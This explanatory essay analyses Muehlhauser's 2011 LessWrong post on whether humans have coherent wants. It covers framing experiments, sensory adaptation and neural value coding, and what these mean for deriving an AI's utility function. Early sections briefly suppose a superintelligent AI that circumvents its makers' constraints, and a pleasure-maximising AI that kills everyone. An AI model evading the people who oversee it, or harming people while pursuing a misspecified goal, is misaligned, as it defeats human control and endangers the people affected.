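# Luke Muehlhauser's "Do Humans Want Things?" and the question of incoherent human preferences

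## What was being asked about human desires before August 2011

On 4 August 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote online as lukeprog, published a short post on the website LessWrong titled *Do Humans Want Things?* In it he asked in what sense human beings want anything. Psychologists had found that people's choices change with the wording of the options, and neuroscientists had found that the senses, and some of the neurons involved in choice, register differences from a baseline rather than absolute amounts. Muehlhauser left the question open and invited readers to work on it. The answer mattered in practice because one plan for making advanced AI safe was to have the machine find out what humans want and then pursue it, which assumes that there is something definite to find.

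Muehlhauser studied psychology at university and then taught himself philosophy and cognitive science. In the months before the post, he was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hired him as a research fellow that September. LessWrong is a group blog about reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, started it in 2009, partly to gather people who could think clearly about AI.

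### An AI that wants what humans want

People around the institute used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI smarter than humans whose goals are good for humans. In an interview with MIRI (2011) a month after the post, Muehlhauser explained why he thought goals mattered more than rules. He argued that an AI whose goals differed from its makers' would eventually find a way around any constraint they put on it, because it would be so much more intelligent than they were. A goal can also sound good and be wrong. His example was an AI whose goal is to maximize pleasure. It might kill everyone by turning most of the Earth's resources into computers, then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat a single blissful experience. People value pleasure, but they also value novelty and exploration, which that goal leaves out.

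In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) concluded that programmers should not try to list human values themselves. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that ten commandments would at best transfer rough versions of ten of them. He wanted the AI to work out the values from humans.

In Yudkowsky's starting example, a man named Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but hasn't helped him, because Fred wanted the box with the diamond. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. In other cases, supplying the missing facts isn't enough. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that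 hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated less he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Muehlhauser gave a milder example of his own. He wanted to eat salty food all day but rather wished he didn't, and he certainly did not want an AI to feed it to him.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to everyone. The AI should pursue what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes agree. The input might be a complete readout of each person's brain state. Yudkowsky called the step from readout to volition "something complicated", so in 2004 the central step was a placeholder. He acknowledged this and said he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

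Yudkowsky also expected some of the wants the AI took as input to contradict themselves, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one tomorrow and would complain if he did not. He called this "muddle". If there was too much of it, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He did not say how much muddle humans have, though the plan depends heavily on it.

### Why the wants have to hang together

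A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how desirable they are. An agent that has one always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the usual argument from economics that a capable AI would end up with such a function. He argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be exploited, which he defined as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values.

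The simplest way to lack a utility function is to have preferences that run in a circle. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) the example is pizza. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If u stands for the numbers, then the three preferences require

u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion),

which makes u(onion) greater than itself. No numbers will do. The circle can also cost money. Offer this person a mushroom slice, and he will pay a penny to have pineapple instead. Offer him onion for the pineapple at no charge, and he accepts, and then he accepts mushroom for the onion. He now holds the slice he began with and has a penny less.

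When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum ½, a fair coin toss that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, so someone with these values should give up an apple for the toss. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every number would not change any choice.

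Preferences are coherent when a utility function can represent them. That rules out circular preferences and preferences that change when the same outcome is described differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. A later essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the claim that incoherent agents must end up with strategies that are worse by their own lights. This dispute matters less to the Friendly AI plan, because the plan had to produce a utility function whether or not that claim is true. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm envisioned an AI whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of affairs. A state of affairs is a way the world could be, such as one's drinking tea, and philosophers usually take desires to be for states of affairs.

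Suppose such an AI has to derive its function from people with circular preferences. Any function it chooses will conflict with at least one of those preferences, and the preferences themselves do not determine which one to override. The programmers have to supply a further principle for choosing, or find a way to derive one from the people. If people instead rate one outcome differently under two descriptions, the AI has two ratings for an outcome to which its function can assign only one number. CEV can handle some of these contradictions, since people might resolve them if they thought longer.

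A worse possibility is that no wants about the state of the world underlie people's contradictory desires. Yudkowsky could correct Fred's choice of box only because Fred consistently wanted the diamond. If Fred only tended to reach for whichever box someone described more attractively, knowing where the diamond was would not reveal what he "really" wanted.

### The metaethics project

Muehlhauser came to this problem through metaethics. Applied ethics deals with particular questions, such as whether lying is ever acceptable, and normative ethics with the principles for answering them. Metaethics concerns what words like "good" mean and whether there are moral facts. He thought an AI project needed metaethics whether or not moral facts exist. If they do, an AI should presumably respect them, and if they don't, people's moral attitudes are still part of what they value.

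Muehlhauser announced a series of posts, "No-Nonsense Metaethics", in *Heading Toward* on 24 April 2011. A few months earlier he had predicted that people could solve metaethics within 15 years, and he now believed much of it could be solved right away. He planned to replace moral terms with the plain facts that speakers use them to refer to, and then to use facts about how minds work to explain why a moral question still feels open afterwards. He would end with what followed for Friendly AI. Some readers were doubtful from the start. One did not see why finer details of the brain, such as the separate roles of pleasure and desire, should matter to metaethics. Muehlhauser agreed that they were not crucial but said they would illustrate what a reduction of moral terms might look like.

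By the summer, Muehlhauser had finished what he regarded as the easy part. Before starting the hard part, he wanted his readers to know three bodies of research. The first was about how human values work, in the brain and in behavior. The second was about extracting preferences from what brains do. Economists had measures such as willingness to pay, and AI researchers had methods of preference elicitation, mostly for software that helps people make decisions. The third was about extrapolation, and philosophers had long written about what a person would want with full information. *Do Humans Want Things?* belongs to the first of these.

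In the interview with MIRI, Muehlhauser said that extraction techniques would be needed because the brain does not seem to encode a coherent set of preferences. In a later outline of the series, *Metaethics*, he wrote of a "Great Chasm" between the "spaghetti code" that produces human behavior and a utility function for what people want. He hoped that extraction and extrapolation would bridge it, though he expected most of the extrapolation methods in his survey to fail. He did not complete the series as planned. lukeprog (2017), in *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, called it unfinished and closed it with a piece adapted from a report for his later employer, the Open Philanthropy Project.

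### A common scale in the brain

Muehlhauser opens the August post by naming two earlier writings on whether humans have desires. One is his own *The Neuroscience of Desire*, from April 2011, which surveys neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value to options and choose between them.

From about 1880 to 1960, economists modeled people as maximizers of expected utility. In the 1950s and 60s they found paradoxes in which ordinary choices break the axioms of those models, and psychologists later discovered framing effects. Behavioral economists responded with models that fitted the data better. Many of these models looked like procedures for processing information, so neuroscientists began looking for those procedures in the brain.

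According to Muehlhauser, researchers had found that the brain makes choices in two stages. First it combines everything about an option into one quantity, its subjective value, which is how much the option is worth to the chooser. It values different kinds of goods on the same scale, so a shopper can choose between apples and oranges. More than a dozen studies located this scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and in the striatum, deeper in the brain. In the second stage, other regions, including parts of the parietal cortex, amplify the differences between the available options, and the brain picks the option with the highest value. Dopamine neurons keep these values up to date by signaling when an experience turns out better than expected. The process is noisy, so people sometimes choose the lesser of two options when they value both nearly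 the same.

Economists had mostly said only that people behave *as if* they maximized utility. If quantities in the brain actually serve as utilities, someone might one day measure them, which was encouraging for the Friendly AI plan. Preferences based on numbers on a single scale cannot be circular. Muehlhauser also told MIRI that the brain encodes the size of expected utilities, not just their ranking, and that this avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of combining many people's rankings into one. That seems too quick, because there is no given way to convert firing rates in one person's brain into firing rates in another's.

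A larger gap is that the scale in these studies ranks only the few options a person is considering at a given moment, while a utility function over states of affairs has to rank ways the world could be, and rank them the same way however they are described. Brain values could be perfectly orderly at every moment and still change when the description changes. Muehlhauser listed how the brain chooses which actions to value as an unsolved problem. He also reported an unresolved dispute over whether the brain has several valuation systems that can disagree about the same action or whether they all feed into one final valuation. He called it too close to call but leaned toward a single valuation, based on a 2010 book by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher.

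### The robot that shoots at blue

The other piece was "To what degree do we have goals?", which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander posted on LessWrong in July 2011 under the name Yvain. The LessWrong Wiki lists it as the tenth of sixteen posts in the sequence *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, and Muehlhauser returned to that robot near the end of his own post.

In the first of them, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Yvain described a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeps the camera around, fires at any part of the image where the blue value passes a threshold, and rolls on. An onlooker would say its goal is to rid the world of blue things. Yvain then imagined the robot in a room with a gray projector that displays a blue hologram. Every time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, to no effect. Next he imagined fitting the camera with a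 lens that inverts colors. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it, and shoots at yellow things instead.

Adding intelligence would not change the robot's behavior if it sat in a side module that could not see or alter the program. The robot could learn exactly how holograms work and would still fire at them. It might conclude from watching itself that it was on a quest against blue, then feel ashamed of its failures and wonder why its will was so weak. Yvain thought it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimizer at all, and called it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." Its builders may have had a goal, but they gave the machine a routine. One could say instead that it minimizes whatever looks blue to its present camera, except holograms, but that would be fitting the description to its behavior after the fact.

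The thought experiment shows that something can look goal-directed without representing a goal anywhere inside it. People do not seem to be entirely like that, since a person who learned about the projector would switch it off. Commenters quickly noticed this, and Wei Dai, a regular on the site, replied that it does not make the problem much easier. He imagined a second robot that does plan ahead, but models the world as a flat grid of colored cells and wants fewer blue ones. Because the real world is not such a grid, it is unclear what this robot wants from it.

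Another commenter answered that we don't need to guess what humans want from their behavior, because we can ask them. A person facing a confusing case can say that he doesn't know what he wants and would like a wiser version of himself to decide. On this view, extrapolation means putting the question to whatever system he would trust to answer it, which is close to the spirit of CEV. The view relies on a link between what people say on reflection and the rest of what moves them. A further reply in the thread questioned that link with the example of a robot that gives the same modest, thoughtful answer when asked what it wants, then goes straight back to shooting at blue.

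## The argument of the post

Muehlhauser starts from a well-known psychology experiment. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 students chose between programs A and B for fighting the disease, and a second group of 155 chose between C and D.

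| Program | Wording | What happens to the 600 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 live, 400 die | 72% |
| B | ⅓ chance that 600 will be saved, ⅔ chance that none will be | ⅓ chance all live, ⅔ chance all die | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 live, 400 die | 22% |
| D | ⅓ chance that nobody will die, ⅔ chance that 600 will | ⅓ chance all live, ⅔ chance all die | 78% |

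If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and B and D are the same gamble. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (⅓ × 600 + ⅔ × 0 = 200), so counting expected lives gives no reason to prefer either option. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure program, compared with only 22% of the second.

In Muehlhauser's summary, A brings to mind the happy thought of saving 200 people and C the dreadful thought of 400 deaths. In their more exact explanation, prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the step from winning $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. The reference point is that everyone dies when the options are worded with "saved", and that everyone lives when they are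 worded with "die".

Suppose felt value grows as the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure program feels better. For losses, 400 certain deaths count as −√400 = −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble feels better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains, but the curve alone produces the switch.

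Muehlhauser worries that an AI that took over desires like these as its goals might bring about one state of the world rather than another merely because of how someone had described the options, which surely nobody wants. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen why the problem is hard to fix. They compared framing to looking at mountains. When two peaks seem to change their relative height as a traveler moves, the traveler knows that some of the impressions are wrong because mountains have true heights, but preferences have no such standard. People who discover that they have contradicted themselves usually want to correct it, but in the disease problem it is not obvious which preference they should give up.

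### What the senses discard

The second part of the argument comes from neurobiology. Muehlhauser took it, along with the outline of the whole post, from a chapter of Paul Glimcher's 2010 book. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a windowless room with Mark, a man in blue jeans, and then moving with him to a park bench in the sun. He says that about 10^17 photons per second come off each square centimeter of the jeans indoors and about 10^23 outdoors, a million times more, but that the jeans look the same blue once the reader's eyes have adjusted. The outdoor figure cannot be right, since that much blue light would carry about 44 kilowatts per square centimeter, several times what the surface of the Sun gives off. But the argument only requires that the jeans look the same when the light changes greatly, and that does happen.

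The eye loses the absolute intensity of light because its rods and cones compute the average light around them and signal only how far the light at each point departs from that average. Muehlhauser calls this subtracting the illuminant, though the eye has to compare ratios rather than differences, because brighter light multiplies the light reflected by everything in view. If a pair of jeans reflects half as much light as its surroundings do on average, it does so both indoors and outdoors. This is useful to an animal that needs to know about the objects near it and rarely needs to know how bright the Sun is. Rods and cones are transducers, the cells that turn a physical stimulus into a nerve signal, so the absolute intensity is lost at the first step, and according to Muehlhauser, nothing later in the brain can recover it.

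Muehlhauser describes the same pattern in the other senses. Sound at a rock concert can be ten orders of magnitude more intense than sound in a quiet room, and the ear adjusts by shifting its reference point. A rose that smells sweet in a bedroom is hard to smell in a field of roses. People feel their clothes when they put them on, but then the nerve endings stop responding except where the cloth moves or presses differently. How salty food tastes depends on how much sodium is already in the blood and the tissues of the mouth.

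A footnote adds that when sensation does rise with the stimulus, it does not rise in proportion. Perceived warmth grows as the temperature of the skin to the power 0.7, and the perceived strength of an electric shock grows as the current to the power 3.5. Doubling the temperature therefore multiplies perceived warmth by about 1.6 (2^0.7), while doubling the current multiplies the perceived shock by about 11.3 (2^3.5). A 22% increase in current is enough to make a shock feel twice as strong.

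These power laws support the argument less than adaptation does. Under a power law, each intensity produces its own sensation, so one could in principle work out the intensity from the sensation. After adaptation, a weakly lit object in a dim room and a strongly lit one in the sun can produce the same signal, so one can't work out the intensity from the signal alone.

### From sensation to wanting

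Glimcher concluded that no part of the nervous system encodes the objective value of consumable rewards, such as food and drink. Muehlhauser infers that brains cannot directly encode value for the objective intensity of a stimulus, because they never receive that information. He adds that neurons in the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex, two regions involved in choice, encode value relative to a reference point. The evidence was less certain for two other regions, but Glimcher told Muehlhauser in June 2011 that he expected the same there.

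Muehlhauser then contrasts these findings with the usual view in philosophy, that desires are for states of affairs. He quotes Timothy Schroeder's *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for this view. Some philosophers think instead that a desire for tea is simply for tea. People talk that way, and animals seem to want things without being able to grasp a proposition. Schroeder replies by asking what would satisfy Nora, who wants tea. She might own a cup that she never drinks, drink one years from now, or drink one soon. If only drinking one soon would satisfy her, we lose little by saying that she wants that state of affairs, and the same is true of an owl that wants a vole.

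The argument can be set out as follows.

1. People choose differently between the same outcomes when the wording changes.
2. So their behavior often depends on how someone frames the options, and not on their wanting a particular state of affairs.
3. The senses signal differences from a reference point and discard absolute intensity.
4. So the brain cannot directly encode value for the absolute intensity of a stimulus.
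5. Neurons in at least two regions involved in choice encode value relative to a reference point, and so do not encode value for objective states of affairs.
6. On the traditional view, to want something is to want a state of affairs.

Muehlhauser asserts the first five claims, hedging the second with "often" and "as far as we can tell". He reports the sixth as the traditional view and says only that folk theories of wanting are beginning to seem naive. He then asks in what sense humans want objective states of affairs, points to the blue-minimizing robot for comparison, and promises an answer in a later post.

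The six premises do not entail that humans want nothing. That conclusion would require another premise, either that a person wants a state of affairs only if some neurons encode value for it directly, or that a person wants it only if they would choose it under every description. Muehlhauser states neither, and his readers soon objected to his inference from the senses to values. He also added the word "objective". Schroeder wrote of conceivable states of affairs that a person has in mind, which allows someone to want an outcome under one description and not under another. That would be a desire in the philosophers' sense, but a utility function over outcomes could not represent it.

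### How well the framing premise holds

The post supports its first premise with a single experiment on 307 students. Much larger later tests have found a real but smaller effect. Effect size is commonly measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The original 1981 effect was 1.13. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples, including groups in Brazil, Turkey and Malaysia, and found an effect of 0.60. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and varied between them little more than would be expected by chance. Anton Kühberger's 1998 analysis of 136 studies, which pooled many versions of the task, found a lower average of 0.31, according to a table in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026).

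In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people, respondents rated their preference between the programs from 1 (strongly for the sure one) to 6 (strongly for the gamble). The average was 2.85 with the "saved" wording and 3.84 with the "die" wording, and a later wave gave nearly the same result. Both averages are close to the midpoint of 3.5, so the wording moved the average respondent from slightly favoring the sure program to slightly favoring the gamble.

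A more basic objection is that the people choosing may not see A and C as the same program. The psychologist David Mandel argued that many hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which is often how people use numbers in conversation. They would then hear "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, A leaves 200 or more people alive and C leaves 200 or fewer, so someone can coherently prefer A to the gamble and the gamble to C. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) recounts that Mandel asked participants how they had understood the number. "At least" was the most common answer, and the framing effect appeared among people who gave it but not among those who had read the number as exact. The few who had read it as "at most" showed the reverse effect. This is suggestive, but Mandel did not assign the readings, so the groups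 may have differed in other ways.

Mandel also tried adding the word "exactly" to the programs. The gap between the two wordings fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per condition the drop was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years and found a 38-point gap among 250 students.

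"Exactly" does not remove every difference, though. A mentions only the survivors and C only the dead, while both gambles state the good and the bad result. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* suggests the effect may come from what the sure option leaves out. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults, using four scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. People took the gamble 11% of the time when they read only the good side of the sure option and the bad side of the gamble. They took it 82% of the time when they read only the bad side of the sure option and the good side of the gamble, and the wording was about losses. When both options were described completely, as in "200 saved and 400 not saved", a gap of about 10 percentage points remained.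 Earlier studies had mostly found no gap with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 people in that comparison, and DeKay had 477.

| Study and wording | Chose the sure option, gains | Chose the sure option, losses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
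| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay, standard wording | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |

More than half of the standard effect in DeKay's study therefore disappears when people get the full description. That part may come from reasonable guesses about missing information, which are compatible with coherent preferences. The remaining 10 points are harder to explain away. In DeKay's best-fitting model, people treat "400 not saved" as milder than "none saved", and "200 do not die" as less good than "none die". If so, they are responding to the wording, since the full description includes all the numbers. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* argues instead that breaking a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment does not show that people do badly in ordinary life. This may be true, but it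 doesn't much help someone who needs a single ranking of outcomes from those people.

The disease experiment also does not show any one person reversing, because each student saw only one wording. If the two groups were alike, then of every 100 people, 72 would choose A given the first wording, and at most 22 of those would choose C given the second, so at least 50 would switch from the sure program to the gamble. For DeKay's complete descriptions, the same reasoning gives only at least about 10 in 100. Even these people may not have two firm and opposite preferences, since someone who is nearly indifferent might answer differently on hearing the same question twice. DeKay also warns against assuming that a difference between groups holds for individuals.

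Another problem in the 1981 article does show incoherence within individuals. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of people, and the opposite pair by 3%. Together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better pair.

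Coherent extrapolated volition could handle this kind of inconsistency, since people who see the sums agree on the answer. The disease problem has no such sum that would bring them to agree. Tversky and Kahneman noted that the theory of rational choice assumes that a person who carefully asks "What do I really want?" will eventually arrive at coherent preferences, and they doubted that assumption.

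The evidence on whether more thought or information helps is mixed. Mandel and Kapler cite a study in which the framing effect vanished when people had to write down a justification for their choice. In their own two experiments, with 506 people, no measure of reflective thinking predicted who would go along with the frame. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports on 548 people who made choices in a conversation, where the effect was strong if the dialogue was complex and weak if it was simple. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let 198 students open up to four cards with further details before choosing. Decisions made after opening at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the gain and loss scenarios, while those made after opening more showed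 no clear gap. But the cards may not have caused the difference, because the students chose how many to open, the gain and loss scenarios were about different topics, and the gain scenarios always came first.

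## The comments and the longer account of August 2011

Commenters on the post mostly criticized the argument from the senses rather than the framing experiment. One pointed out that when the eye discards the sun's brightness, people lose only something they would have ignored anyway. Another, Kaj, had expected Muehlhauser to use vision to make the opposite point, that animals needed eyes that compensate for changes in lighting to survive, but evolution put no such pressure on judgments about abstract value, so those judgments work less well than vision.

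Kaj was right that the two cases are opposites. People in the disease experiment respond differently to the same outcomes, while people looking at blue jeans respond in the same way to very different amounts of light. Someone whose preferences worked as well as color vision would rate programs A and C the same.

Muehlhauser agreed that framing mattered more, but he denied that the senses discard only what is irrelevant. Suppose someone has a neurological disorder that a 140-volt shock would cure. Nerve endings don't transmit the absolute strength of a shock, so if the brain could assign value only to stimuli, and not to propositions or imagined situations, it could not assign value to a 140-volt shock in particular. A reader objected that the brain would register the voltage by being cured or not. Muehlhauser replied that this still would not let neurons encode value for 140 volts.

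The example is weak because its "if" doesn't hold for a real patient, who can hear from a doctor that 140 volts is the right dose, read the number off a dial, and want that dose. Muehlhauser knew this, since he added that he would later describe how the brain values options using a model of the world. The example shows what one mechanism cannot do by itself, and Kaj's objection stands.

Two weeks later, Muehlhauser used a better example from Glimcher. An animal leaves its nest well hydrated but low on sugar. It walks west to a lake and finds the water unpalatable. The next day, in the same condition, it walks east and finds sweet dried apricots. If it remembers only how the two tasted, it will go east even when it wakes up thirsty. Here the baseline does distort what the animal seeks. Real brains seem to avoid this error, at least partly. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex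 and the Computation of Subjective Value*, review experiments in which animals change their choices after eating their fill of one food. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, greatly reduces this change.

### Wanting what one cannot sense

Another critic wrote that he could easily care whether he had $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although his nerves do not run to the bank's computers. He could also care whether his wife loved him, which he had to infer from subtle evidence. Muehlhauser answered that this was exactly the puzzle, and asked how people can be said to value something if their brains do not encode value for it. But the critic had denied that premise. Even if the senses lose information about a quantity, the brain can still represent the quantity in another way, for example after reading a bank statement.

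A third reader pressed the same point, arguing that Muehlhauser's own sentences referred to objective intensities, so his brain had some access to them, and it would be surprising if motivation had none. After several exchanges, Muehlhauser restated his claim, saying that neuroscientists had discovered a mechanism that encodes the value of stimuli in firing rates, and that this particular mechanism cannot encode value for objective intensities.

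He also edited the post. He had called the finding "another problem" for human values and their extrapolation, and he changed this to "another constraint" for theories about them. In the claim that brains cannot encode value for the "objective properties" of stimuli, he changed "properties" to "intensities" and added "directly". The new wording is accurate, but it gives little reason to doubt that humans want things, because people can want things they cannot sense, as patients do when they ask for X-rays.

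One comment states the problem better than the post does. Some values concern a person's own sensations, and for those it does not matter what information the senses discard. Others concern the state of the world, and brains may not attach consistent values to their symbolic representations of it. The disease experiment showed this second problem, since its two wordings are different symbolic representations of the same outcome.

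Someone else suggested that an agent has a goal to the extent that it picks its actions for their effect on that goal. People choosing between the disease programs are trying to affect who lives, not the wording, even though the wording influences their choice. On this view, framing interferes with their goal but does not show that they lack one. The test does not identify which of two contradictory choices serves the goal better, though, and an AI would need to know that.

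### Inconsistent wants

One reader objected that people may want things inconsistently, and that it would be premature to conclude that they want nothing. Perhaps someone just wants the taste of tea and adapts that desire to whatever cup is at hand. The same reader added that goals gain force when people write them down and tell others, who can then help or hold them to their goals. The objection seems right, but Muehlhauser had only asked whether humans want things, so it corrects a likely misreading of the post more than the post itself. It also doesn't help the Friendly AI plan, which needed coherent wants.

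One reader hoped to recover coherent values mathematically. If happiness is roughly the rate at which utility changes, and other values also reflect changes, adding up the changes could give the underlying levels. The reader worried that circular values might leave the equations with more than one solution.

The values people place on changes can also be impossible to match with any set of levels. If each state has a fixed level, the changes around any closed loop must add up to zero. Suppose that getting a mug feels like +1 and losing it feels like −2, since people often weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone who gets a mug and then loses it is back where he started, but the changes add up to −1. No pair of levels for "mug" and "no mug" fits both changes, just as no numbers fit circular preferences about pizza.

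### What moves people and what should

The longest exchange was about the words "motivation", "value" and "want". The reader who had pressed Muehlhauser about objective intensities thought it was misleading to use these words for a pattern of behavior or neural firing. "Do we want X?" sounds like "Should we pursue X?", but the answers may have little to do with each other. A mechanism that drives most of what people do might be one they ought to remove, like pain.

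Muehlhauser replied that he was using the words as neuroscientists use them. For now he wanted a correct description of what makes humans act, and he would apply it to normative questions later. The critic accepted the clarification but remained "deeply skeptical" that descriptive understanding could help with Friendly AI.

Neither side clearly won this argument. The post was less purely descriptive than Muehlhauser claimed, because it opened with a worry about what an AI should do with human desires. But the critic's skepticism goes too far if the AI is to start from people as they are, as it would under coherent extrapolated volition. Someone would then have to know which parts of a brain's activity count as wants. Neuroscience could help them find candidates, but they would need another way to decide which to keep.

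### Absolute value in April, relative value in August

One commenter spent an evening looking for research that would refute the claim that neurons encode value only relative to a reference point. The best candidate was an experiment by the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, in which monkeys chose between juices and neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex encoded value "in a linear way". The commenter took this to be absolute coding, but admitted that there was about as much evidence on the other side.

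Muehlhauser's own statements about how the brain encodes value had shifted. In April, in *The Neuroscience of Desire*, he called the values in the brain's valuation areas "absolute (and thus transitive)". Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. On 4 August he described the coding of value as "reference-dependent". On 19 August he published "A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation", a 20-page tutorial based largely on Glimcher's book. There he returned to absolute value, writing that the neurons that make the choice encode each option's value relative to the others, so other neurons must encode it in a more absolute form.

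Glimcher's argument for this supposes that someone learns to choose between goods A and B, and separately between goods C and D. Suppose also that the brain stores only each good's share of its pair's total value. If A is worth 1,000,000 and the pair is worth 1,100,000, the brain stores A as 1,000,000 / 1,100,000 ≈ 0.91.

| Good | Worth | Learned alongside | Stored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | B | 0.91 |
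| B | $100,000 | A | 0.09 |
| C | $1,000 | D | 0.91 |
| D | $100 | C | 0.09 |

Offered B or C, this person takes C and passes up $100,000 worth of goods for $1,000 worth. The stored numbers rank A and C equally, and both above B and D, which are also equal. This ranking is badly wrong about the money, but it contains no cycle, because no set of fixed numbers can produce one. Muehlhauser's conclusion that people with purely relative coding would routinely violate transitivity therefore does not follow. As Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain, a cycle requires the value of a good to change with the good beside it, so that A is worth more next to B than next to C.

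Glimcher's conclusion holds even without the cycle. People do not choose $1,000 over $100,000, so their brains must store more than how each good ranks within its pair.

But people can make this kind of mistake with unfamiliar options. Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) describes a 2015 experiment in which people learned which of two options was more rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less punishing. The experimenters then offered them a choice between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. People tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them, as if they remembered only that it had been the better of its pair.

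### Three meanings of "relative"

Muehlhauser used "relative" in three ways, and distinguishing them makes his statements easier to reconcile. First, sensory systems signal a stimulus relative to its surroundings or to the state of the body. Second, dopamine neurons signal reward relative to what the animal expected. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz that Muehlhauser describes in the tutorial, monkeys heard a tone and then got a drop of water. With training, their dopamine neurons came to fire at the tone instead of the water, and fired less than usual if no water followed the tone. Third, neurons in the parietal cortex signal how good an option is relative to the other available options.

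The difference matters for deriving a utility function. Coding relative to the surroundings loses information but does not by itself make people inconsistent, whereas coding relative to expectations can. An employee who expected $60,000 feels a salary of $50,000 as a loss, while one who expected $40,000 feels it as a gain, so the same salary has two values unless disappointment counts as part of the outcome. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, whom Muehlhauser quotes, used a model of this kind to predict that shoppers will pay more for shoes they had thought they would probably buy. Coding relative to the other options is the kind that could produce preference cycles.

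In April, "absolute" meant that a good's value does not depend on the alternatives, and on 4 August, "reference-dependent" meant that neurons measure value from a baseline. These are compatible, because a neuron can measure a good's value from a baseline regardless of the alternatives. But Muehlhauser treated the second statement as equivalent to saying that the neurons "do not encode value for objective states of affairs", which is a much stronger claim.

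### What the recordings show

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, had already tested whether a good's value depends on the alternatives by recording from neurons in monkeys. A neuron's response to one good usually did not depend on what else was available, and they concluded that these neurons encode "economic value, not relative preference". This property, which they call menu invariance, would explain why choices are mostly transitive. Consistent with this, patients with orbitofrontal lesions made intransitive choices between foods significantly more often than matched controls in a study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review.

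The same neurons are relative in another way. They adjust to the range of values on offer, which is called range adaptation. In slides from a talk, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) gives a formula for it, which in slightly different notation is

firing rate = c + k × V/ΔV.

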